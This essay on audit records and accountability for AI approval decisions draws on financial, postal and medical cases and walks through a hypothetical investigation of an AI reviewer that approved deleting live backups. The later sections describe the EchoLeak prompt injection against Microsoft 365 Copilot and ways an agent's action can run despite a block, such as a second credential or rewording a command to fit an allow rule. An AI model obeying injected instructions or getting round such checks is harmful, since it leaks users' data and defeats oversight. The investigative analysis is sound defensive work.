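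The regulators' final report on the May 6 flash crash appeared at the end of September. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the regulators concluded that one trader had set off the crash by selling 75,000 futures contracts through an algorithm. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) explains that even after months of work, its staff could not accurately rebuild the lists of outstanding orders from that day. One data source covered completed trades but not orders, and gave the date of each trade without the time. Another left out activity on the exchanges. The same customer could also appear under different names at different brokers.

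FINRA ran over 40 billion checks a day on the reports it received and rejected almost 425,000 reports, which the firms then had to correct. But if one firm reported sending an order to another, and the second reported no such order, FINRA only marked the records as unmatched. Neither firm corrected them, so the contradiction stayed in the data permanently. More checking within each firm would not have solved this. A deployer and a model provider could also keep logs that are each internally consistent but contradict each other, unless their contract requires them to resolve mismatches.

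### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed a single audit trail for the whole market less than three weeks after the 2010 crash and adopted it as Rule 613 in 2012. This Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records each order from its origin through routing, changes, and cancellation or execution. The exchanges declared it fully implemented in July 2024.

The original proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would have given every order one identifier for its whole life. The SEC dropped that requirement, and CAT now links identifiers in what its operators call a daisy chain. If a broker's order A17 becomes order X902 at an exchange, a record with both numbers connects them. This method would also suit an agent that delegates work to another company's agent, since the two companies would not have to agree on a numbering system. However, one handoff recorded without both numbers would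 break the chain.

CAT also limits how far clocks may differ from the US government's atomic clock. According to the CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?*, brokers' clocks must be accurate to within 50 milliseconds and exchanges' clocks to within 100 microseconds. Clocks used only for manual orders may be off by up to a second.

Two brokers' clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds. Automated traders often act faster than that, so the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) can't always put two brokers' orders in sequence. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC's latest proposal would require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and to keep the results for at least three years.

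The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016, the Commission estimated annual costs of about $55.8 million, but the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports an initial 2025 budget of more than $248 million. The 2016 plan's estimate was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives roughly $1.60 per million events. CAT was expensive because it recorded so many events, and a deployer with 50,000 approvals a month would record far fewer.

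Cost cuts, including storing less data, have reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million. In March 2026, the SEC allowed the operators to delete data more than three years old, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

CAT's critics also objected to keeping every investor's trades in one database. The head of the American Securities Association called CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The 2016 plan would have required CAT to hold social security numbers, birth dates and addresses. The SEC removed these requirements in stages, and in January 2026 it let the operators delete the personal details they had already collected.

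The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one customer across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. Deployers of AI systems could similarly identify users by code in the approval log and keep their names in a separate system with stricter access. This would not fully protect users' identities, because an approval record also contains what the user typed, which can reveal who they are.

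Who should run and pay for CAT is still unsettled. A federal court invalidated its funding plan in July 2025, and other lawsuits challenge the SEC's power to require the database at all. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, run CAT itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report largely the same data as now. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC's chairman expects the transition will probably not finish until late 2027, according to Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*.

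### Knight Capital

Even a good record helps only if someone acts on it. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, although its computers had been sending warnings since before the market opened.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, the firm had written new code for the system that sent orders to exchanges, but a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old, unused function called Power Peg. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function started. It kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

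No second technician had checked the release, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. A reviewer who approved only the installation plan would not have caught the mistake, because the plan was sound. Someone, or a simple program, had to compare the eight servers afterwards. The result field in an approval record should list each target separately, because a single entry of "deployed" would have hidden the server that the technician missed.

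From about 8 a.m., Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. A list of the version running on each server might have prevented that mistake.

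The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. When an AI reviewer repeatedly returns errors or approves far more deletions than usual, its deployer has the same choice Knight had that morning. The deployer can send a message that someone may read later, or have the software stop further deletions until a person responds.

### Horizon

Knight's staff gave too little attention to what their computers showed, but the British Post Office and courts relied too heavily on Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for post office branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many of the branches, generally had to make up any shortfall that Horizon showed. Faults in the software could produce a shortfall when no money was missing.

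Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before that, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The rise in convictions after the software changed was a good reason to examine it.

The UK Post Office maintained for years that nobody could remotely alter a branch's accounts in Horizon, its accounting system. In December 2019, the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could insert, change or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look like the subpostmaster's own. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions linked to Horizon.

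Subpostmasters in these branches did reconcile their accounts, by counting their cash and comparing it with Horizon's figure. When the two disagreed, the Post Office assumed that Horizon was right and that the subpostmaster had taken the money or made a mistake. Finding out which of two conflicting records is wrong takes further evidence. Here that was mainly Fujitsu's detailed transaction data, which subpostmasters could not obtain for themselves.

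### The presumption that the computer is right

The law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Law Commission, an official law reform body, recommended repealing this rule in 1997, as the Post Office wanted. The repeal took effect in 2000, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier held the fault records.

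The UK government acknowledged the problem in January 2025, when it asked for views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026, the legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) on an amendment that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence in criminal cases. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister, Lord Stockwood, on work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". The legal presumption on computer evidence still appears to be in force.

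An approval log can also name the wrong person even if nobody has falsified it. Older versions of Claude Code, for example, recorded some failed permission requests as refusals by the user. Suppose the log for the bucket deletion contained "approved by user 118", but that user denied approving it. If the company presumed that its log was right, the user would have to find a fault in software that only the company can inspect.

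The company should have to produce its evidence first. This would include the known faults in that version of the software, a list of everyone who could edit the log, a history of their changes, and the results of checking the log against outside records. But a rule as strict as section 69 could exclude a record because of a trivial fault, even if the record is accurate on the disputed point. The company could reasonably use a lightly checked log to decide what to fix in its software, but it should check the log much more thoroughly before using it to discipline the user.

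## Medical records

A hospital that investigates a doctor's decision usually has two records of it, the chart and the access log. In the chart, the doctor writes what she found, what she decided and why. The hospital's software automatically records in the access log who opened, changed or printed each part of the chart, and when. Doctors can't normally edit the access log.

An approval record combines the two. The rationale resembles a chart entry, and the times and identifiers resemble the access log.

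### HIPAA and Part 11

HIPAA is the 1996 US law behind the country's main privacy and security rules for health data. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data, and to review the logs regularly. The rule doesn't specify which events to record or how long to keep the logs. Separate certification standards for medical record software require log entries to include the date and time, the patient, the user and the type of action.

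The FDA's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, is stricter, but it applies to records that the agency's other rules require, such as a drug factory's production records or clinical trial data, and not to ordinary hospital charts. The software must keep a time-stamped audit trail of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change may not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. A deployer that stored its approvals for six years but the history of edits to them for only 30 days would not meet that last requirement.

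Part 11 also requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Stating the meaning would be useful in approval records too, because "Signed by user 118" could mean that the user approved the bucket deletion or only that he read the entry about it the next morning.

### Correcting a chart

A doctor corrects a paper chart by drawing a single line through the mistake, so that it stays legible, and dating and initialling the correction. In an electronic chart, she writes a dated addendum, and the software keeps the original. Patients can also ask for corrections under HIPAA. A hospital that agrees must at least attach or link the correction to the disputed entry. If it refuses, the patient can add a statement of disagreement.

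An addendum can correct an entry without replacing it. Suppose a doctor writes "no known allergies", prescribes penicillin, and learns the next day that the patient once reacted badly to it. The reaction belongs in an addendum because the original entry, though wrong about the patient, accurately shows what the doctor believed when she prescribed the drug. The engineer's discovery that the deleted bucket held live backups likewise belongs in an addendum. If someone added it to the stored input, the reviewer would appear to have known about the backups at the time of the decision.

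### When the log contradicts the doctor

In malpractice cases, patients' lawyers use access logs to check what doctors say they did. If a doctor testifies that she read a blood test before sending a patient home, the log can show whether her account opened it. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York court ordered a hospital to hand over its log to a plaintiff who wanted to determine how involved the attending physician had been in a patient's emergency care.

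The best-known example of an audit trail exposing a false medical record is the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor. He killed his patient Winifred Mellor on 11 May 1998, then added entries to her chart to suggest a history of heart trouble. He dated one entry, about chest pain, August 1997, but the software had separately stored the time he typed it, the afternoon of her death. Without that record, the chart would have supported his account. When police showed him the stored time, he said he couldn't remember making the entry. In January 2000, a jury convicted him of murdering Mellor and 14 other patients.

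An access log shows that an account opened a test result, but not that the doctor read it. A colleague may have opened it on a computer the doctor left logged in. An AI reviewer's record can be better evidence of what the reviewer saw, because a reliable copy of the rendered input establishes that the model processed a fact, whether or not the fact affected the verdict.

### Reasons for overriding drug alerts

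Prescribing software warns doctors about possible problems, such as a new drug that may interact with one the patient already takes. The doctor can override most warnings, and many systems ask for a reason first. Each override is an approval, often with a reason that a busy doctor has to supply in a few seconds.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covers three years of drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 31 months of alerts of all kinds at two hospitals in Riyadh. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that can endanger patients with weak kidneys. In each study, reviewers checked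 a sample of overridden alerts against patients' charts or clinical criteria.

| Study | Alerts | Share overridden | Overrides sampled | Share judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | 24,849 | 60.2% | 496 | 68.2% |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | 4,446,730 | 95.2% | 307 | 79.5% |
| *Understanding physicians’ behavior* | 4,120 | 78.2% | 289 | 29.4% |

These figures don't give a general rate of inappropriate overrides, because the Harvard sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often and the Riyadh sample heavily overrepresented rare kinds of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 such studies, found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

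The reasons prescribers recorded were often worse than their decisions to override. At the Harvard practices, a prescriber had to choose a reason from a list before continuing. The most common choice was "will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues checked 121 appropriate overrides with that reason and found that the prescriber had done the monitoring in only 43. Prescribers who chose "other" were supposed to add an explanation. They chose it as their only reason 98 times and left the explanation blank in 80 of those cases.

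In Riyadh, "physician approved override" accounted for 43.3% of the recorded reasons and "no overridden reason selected" for another 37.7%. About four in five overrides had either no reason or one that only restated the decision. Doctors could also type an explanation, but 68% of the 13,461 they entered were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Doctors often justify overriding an alert by saying what they will do later. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a third hospital, where physicians overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. They said they would monitor the patient in 33.0% of the overrides and adjust the dose in 27.1%. Such a reason can turn out to be false if the doctor doesn't follow through, even if the doctor meant it when entering it.

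Even the count of overrides depends on how the software links events. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, because many doctors who seemed to accept a warning later ordered the same drug again. An AI agent can likewise propose a blocked command again, so an approval record needs links to earlier attempts.

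### Copied notes

Doctors also save time by copying old notes. Michael Wang and colleagues (2017) analyzed 23,630 hospital progress notes from the University of California, San Francisco. Clinicians had typed only 18% of the text and copied 46%, and the software had imported the rest, including test results. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) studied more than 100 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found that 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient.

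Copying text from an earlier note can be reasonable, since a patient's history doesn't change every day. But the copied text appears under the new note's date. "No chest pain" in Thursday's note may describe Monday's examination, and a reader can't tell unless the software marks the sentence as copied.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system where follow-up for abnormal test results comes late, in many cases after a doctor used an AI system to draft the visit note. Investigators would need to know which version of the system wrote each draft, with which settings, and how often doctors accepted drafts with hardly any changes, but the signed notes alone don't contain this information.

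### Rationales that nobody reads

These studies suggest that requiring a rationale ensures only that the field isn't left blank. Doctors learned which entry got them past the warning fastest, and the software accepted "CCCC" as an explanation.

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired of typing, so it would rarely write "CCCC" and would more likely write a fluent sentence for every approval, such as "The deletion is consistent with the user's request". A plausible stock phrase is harder for a program to catch than nonsense, because it looks like a reason. A deployer can count how often each phrase occurs. If the same sentence accompanies four in ten approvals, including those of very different actions, an investigator learns about as much from it as from "physician approved override".

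Slight and colleagues used a better test, comparing the stated reason with what happened next. If the reviewer approves a deletion because the agent "will first confirm that a newer backup exists", the software should treat this as a condition and block the deletion until that check succeeds.

Asking for fewer reasons also helps. The Riyadh hospitals' software generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and nobody could write a considered explanation for each. Reviewers judged most of the sampled Riyadh overrides appropriate, so an empty reason doesn't prove that a decision was bad, but an investigator has to work out afterwards which overrides were inappropriate.

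### AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI service called Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for a $4 fee. The state suspended parts of its law to allow this. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the trial's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its heading still includes the word "draft".

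The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If the renewal fits its clinical guidelines, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy, and otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Under the agreement, doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% each month. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

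Under the agreement, "every decision point" will be logged and available for review. The agreement doesn't define a decision point, list any fields, require the model's version or set a retention period. A log that contained only "interaction check: passed" would arguably comply, but nobody could later tell which medicines the system had checked. Doctronic must also send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and how often doctors agreed with them, plus redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. Those reports help the state judge the service as a whole, but they would rarely settle a dispute over one renewal.

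The agreement also exempts the AI system from a telehealth provider's usual duty to create medical records, keep them and make them available to each patient. Privacy law still applies, so a patient may be able to request any records Doctronic keeps.

A renewal can also carry the name of a doctor or other provider who didn't make the decision. The agreement protects these providers from discipline if they were only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic must tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI system, but *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, lists how prescription records will show this as an open question. A prescription has a field for the prescriber but may not have one for whether a person or an AI system approved it.

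The first results from Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah show why a record should preserve disagreement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The agreement rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when at least one of two doctors accepted it. Doctronic has publicly cited the 97% figure, which leaves out objections made by only one doctor. According to later figures from the radio station KUER, cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, and both doctors disagreed with it over safety in 13 of the reviewed renewals.

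The system's input may be a bigger problem than its log. Nonalgorithmic cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that found no public evidence that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on its list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require regular blood tests. The system asks patients about their tests, so its log could contain everything it received and still lack the result that should have stopped the renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to patients' existing records a condition of the pilot. At the least, the log should distinguish a patient's report of a normal test from the test result itself.

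Utah has since approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

### Automated approval of insurance requests

American insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a process called prior authorization. In June 2025, large insurers pledged that by 2027 they would give at least 80% of their approvals in real time when the request is electronic and complete. At that speed, software has to make most of the decisions.

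The record-keeping rules focus on refusals, as do the state laws that bar AI systems from denying care. Since January 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans and several other types of insurer to give a specific reason when they refuse a request. When they approve a request, they have to report only the result and when the authorization ends. Medicare's own trial of AI screening, which began in six states that month, requires a licensed clinician to decide refusals but not approvals.

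If an insurer's software wrongly approves a treatment, an auditor can compare the request with the patient's chart, which the doctor keeps independently. An auditor checking a Utah prescription renewal may have no second record to compare, because the patient might not have seen a doctor for months.

### What a doctor can add from memory

Gaps in a patient's chart are tolerable because its author can usually answer questions. A lawyer can ask a doctor why she overrode a warning and compare her answer with the access log and her colleagues' accounts. She may remember the decision poorly after several years, and she has a motive to defend herself. But questioning can bring out a fact nobody wrote down, such as a phone call from the patient that morning.

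An AI reviewer doesn't remember a decision unless software stores it, so questioning the model later can't recover a fact that nobody recorded. Rerunning the decision can partly replace questioning while the model snapshot is available, but it can't recover an input that nobody saved.

A lawyer could question one of Utah's named prescribers about a harmful renewal, but the prescriber would have no memory of the case, having never dealt with the patient. The patient may remember her own answers, though perhaps not the exact questions. The investigation would depend on Doctronic's log for everything else.

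## Investigating a bad approval, and whether the record makes anyone accountable

The engineer can't ask an AI reviewer what it remembers, so stored records are the only way to work out why the bucket deletion was approved. Duraphe (2026) writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that most enterprises assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, until an incident makes them check. The standard in the title is the Model Context Protocol, which is commonly used to connect agents to company systems and has no built-in rules for tracing or logging.

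### Working through the bucket deletion

Suppose the deployer kept the whole minimum record and can still run the model snapshot. The results below are invented.

The engineer starts with a timeline. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, recommends describing an agent's incident as a trajectory, the whole series of steps that led to the harm. Here the series begins with the backup job that wrote to the bucket at 02:00 and continues past the deletion at 14:03:09. The same job should have failed the next night because the bucket was gone. If it sent an error message, the timeline should show who received it, since that person could have had a new backup made three months before anyone needed one.

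Next, the engineer rebuilds the rendered input. It contains the user's request and storage policy 3, but not the date of the last write, which the software withheld. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also recommends keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it. For a deletion, that would include a list of what the bucket contained.

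The engineer then replays the decision 20 times and gets 18 approvals, so the original approval was no fluke. She changes one thing at a time to look for the cause.

| Change to the stored input | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Bucket renamed "pg-archive-old" | 17 |
| Bucket renamed "db-backups-main" | 7 |
| Request changed to "clean up the backups" | 8 |
| Date of the last write added | 3 |

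The first renaming is a control that changes the name but keeps the word "old", and the reviewer approves about as often as before. Removing "old" from either the name or the request more than halves the approvals, so the matching word probably misled the reviewer. The name "db-backups-main" might itself suggest a bucket in use, but that wouldn't explain why changing the request also reduces approvals. Adding the date has the largest effect, so its absence mattered too.

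Testing many changes will eventually produce a false lead. If the engineer tests 20 changes that have no real effect, and accepts a 5% chance of a false finding on each, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. She should repeat any promising result with new runs before acting on it.

The last step is to search the log for other approvals with the same cause. Suppose it contains 90 decisions from those three months about deleting something the user hadn't named. In 30 of them, a descriptive word such as "old" or "test" appeared in both the request and the target's name, and the reviewer approved 12 of those 30. It approved only three of the other 60. Approval was eight times as likely when a word matched. This fits the replays, although the two groups may also differ in other ways. A deployer that had kept only approvals couldn't make this comparison, because it depends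 on the 75 blocked requests.

The search also finds 14 other deletions that broke storage policy 3, and someone should check immediately whether the company can still replace that data. Before changing the reviewer's instructions, the engineer can test the new version on all 15 inputs. She should also test it on a few hundred legitimate deletions, because a reviewer that blocked everything would pass the first test.

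### Kinds of cause

The investigation can end in several findings, and each calls for a different repair.

| Finding | Evidence for it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | Adding a withheld fact changes the verdict | What the software passes to the reviewer |
| Bad policy | The reviewer followed the rules, and the rules allowed the harm | The rules |
| Model error | The input contained the rule and the facts, and the reviewer approved anyway | The instructions or the model |
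| Manipulated input | The input contains text meant to sway the reviewer, and removing it changes the verdict | Which sources can reach the reviewer |
| Action ran despite a block | The verdict was "block", but an independent record shows the action | The software that enforces verdicts |

The bucket deletion involved both a missing input and a model error. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors such as training and standing instructions, contextual factors such as tools and outside information, and cognitive errors. They expect overlaps and treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes that can include all three. The categories are meant to suggest corrections, so an investigator needn't spend long deciding which one a cause belongs to.

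They divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. These terms describe visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. The reviewer might have overlooked storage policy 3, taken "the old backups" to mean the bucket, or interpreted both correctly and approved anyway. A single-token approval gives the engineer little evidence of which happened.

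Manipulated input can be just as hard to investigate. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to find out. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that manipulated text may exist only briefly, before or during the action, so an investigator who arrives later may find a clean web page or an empty memory file.

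If an action ran despite a block, the reviewer gave the right answer, so replaying the decision won't explain how the action ran. The agent may have acted without waiting, used a second password that bypassed the check, or reworded the command so that it matched an allow rule. The engineer has to examine the gateway and the access settings instead.

### Recovering evidence when the log is missing

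Some investigations have no log to start from. Text that several agents wrote often ends up in an email or report with no record of which agent wrote which part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to recover that information from the text alone.

The method must be set up before the agents write anything. Each agent's software uses a secret key to make some tokens slightly more likely than others. Readers won't notice the effect, but an auditor who holds the keys can score each stretch of text against every agent and find where the best match changes. On texts written by four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini, given only the text and the number of agents, assigned at most 32% correctly.

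The recovered names also helped to identify which agent caused a failure. The test used transcripts in which people had already marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. Without agents' names, three AI-based search methods found the responsible agent in 0% to 4% of cases. With names recovered from the hidden signal, they found it in 22% to 24%, so most of their answers were still wrong.

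The method assumes that every agent cooperates, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal. It would help little with a one-token approval, which is too short to carry a usable signal. *Auditable Agents* presents these experiments as evidence that some accountability can survive the loss of logs, but concedes that recovery can't check policies or repair altered records. If the deployer had lost the record for 14:03:07, the method might identify which agent wrote a report about the clean-up, but it couldn't show whether the rule about named buckets was followed.

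### Using an AI system to read the logs

With intact transcripts, the same three search methods identified the responsible agent in 35% to 54% of cases and the exact step in 12.5% to 25.5%. Newer models may do better, but these figures are a reason to be cautious about leaving an investigation to an AI system.

The AI agent that first analyses Codex security alerts at OpenAI has the narrower task of helping the security team separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need escalation. People decide what to escalate, which limits the damage from a wrong analysis as long as they also check some of the cases the agent doesn't mark as serious.

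OpenAI's account gives no error rate for this triage agent. A deployer could measure one by adding known bad approvals to the queue and counting how many the agent dismisses. The bucket deletion would be a good test case because it was an ordinary command with a valid approval. A triage agent that interpreted "the old backups" as the reviewer did would probably classify it as expected behaviour. The deletion might not reach the queue at all, since triage begins with an alert and an approved deletion may not trigger one.

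### Does accountability need a record?

Nian and colleagues claim in *Auditable Agents* that accountability requires auditability. For approvals, this claim rests on three premises: holding anyone accountable for a decision requires someone who can judge it, judging it requires reconstructing it, and reconstructing it requires a record. If these premises are true, nobody can be held accountable for an approval that left no record. They don't imply that a record is enough to hold someone accountable.

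The first premise depends on what accountability means. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This makes the premise true by definition, because without someone to judge the actor there is no forum and therefore no accountability.

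The law can also make a company pay for certain harm without anyone judging the decision, because under strict liability the company is liable even if it wasn't at fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies strict liability to defective products, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money, so the directive would do little for a company that lost its backups. A contract can also assign responsibility without an investigation, and not necessarily to the party that chose the agent. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer.

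Under strict liability, the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive. The manufacturer often holds that evidence, so a court can order it to disclose what it has. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that if the company doesn't comply, the court will presume the product was defective. The law can therefore assign responsibility because a record is missing from the case. But the presumption doesn't identify whether the input, the policy or the model needs repair.

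Europe's rules remain incomplete. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after the withdrawal of a proposed AI liability directive.

The second premise holds for a particular approval but not for the decision to use the reviewer. A customer could reasonably criticise a deployer for relying on a reviewer with a high miss rate to protect its only backups, without knowing what happened at 14:03:07. For that, the customer would need the reviewer's test results and the name of whoever accepted them.

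The third premise is true only if "record" includes traces that nobody made for an audit. Investigators can establish the deletion from the cloud service's log even if the approval log is empty, just as crash investigators learned from bolt holes that a door plug had no bolts. An AI reviewer's verdict leaves fewer such traces than a physical mistake, so the premise is stronger for approvals than for most human work.

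The argument holds for the question most investigators ask, which is whether a particular approval complied with a particular rule and, if it didn't, who was responsible. Nian and colleagues haven't shown how well the process works in practice. They tested parts of it with their own tools and acknowledge that they haven't fully audited a deployed system.

### A record that nobody has to answer for

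Bovens's definition also explains why a good record may not change anything. Publishing information isn't accountability, because publication doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine the information. His definition includes the possibility of consequences, which separates being held to account from merely providing information.

The engineer's investigation falls short of this. She works for the company that deployed the reviewer, and nothing obliges it to explain what she found to the customers who lost data. The company may still learn from her findings. To hold it accountable, those customers would need a contract or a court that could make it answer questions and pay for the loss. They would also need access to the evidence, which the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases lacked.

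Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, reach a similar conclusion about algorithms. They criticise the assumption that anyone who can see inside a system can understand and govern it, and list ten limits of transparency. One is that exposure works only on those who are vulnerable to it. Another is that an organisation can bury important documents under a mass of trivial ones. A deployer that gave a customer 150,000 approvals in no particular order would be transparent in a way that didn't help the customer. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience.

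The record must also identify someone who can be held accountable, since a model can't pay damages or lose its job. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was running, who approved its release and who authorised any emergency changes, but that information is often spread over several systems and email threads. For the bucket deletion, the record would need to show who chose the reviewer, who wrote storage policy 3 and who decided to withhold tool results. Neely reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people or companies accountable for tasks they give to AI agents.

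### Will companies keep fewer records?

If customers can use approval records in court, a deployer has a reason to record less. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) offers some evidence from a related field, based on accounts from more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others of what happens after a cyberattack. Lawyers often run the investigation so that its findings stay confidential in a later lawsuit. They tell technical investigators not to recommend improvements, refuse to share written findings with insurers and regulators, and increasingly ask for no final report, so the company has less to learn from.

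Interviews can't establish how common each practice is, and these findings concern reports that people write after an attack. Software writes approval records automatically, so a deployer would have to reduce its logging in advance, before knowing which records would help or hurt it. The concern is still reasonable, particularly for rationales, which are easy to switch off and might contain an embarrassing sentence.

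One reply is to protect the investigation but not the original evidence. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping incident response material confidential while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. The protection wouldn't cover security measures from before the incident, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Under a similar rule for AI approvals, the engineer could write frankly about what went wrong, and the record for 14:03:07 would remain available to the customers.

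Replay results would need an exception, because nobody can repeat the runs once the provider retires the model snapshot. The company should have to disclose those results along with the original record. The interviews are good evidence that fear of lawsuits distorts investigations, but they don't show whether this remedy would help. Blame-free inquiries in aviation are a more established example of protected reporting, but they depend on an independent investigator, which AI approvals lack.

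Protection works better if the company also loses something by having no record. Under the presumption in the product liability directive, for example, withheld evidence counts against whoever holds it. Customers could ask for a similar contract clause that treats any deletion without an approval record as unauthorised.

### Reasons written to please auditors

Scrutiny can also change the reasons people give. *Transparency is Surveillance* (Nguyen, 2022) builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that experts who must explain themselves to the public may invent reasons to give it. Nguyen fears a worse effect, that experts will stop acting on anything outsiders can't follow. His example is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities largely by the share of their money that reached the people they were meant to help. Charities responded by cutting staff and equipment they needed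 to work well.

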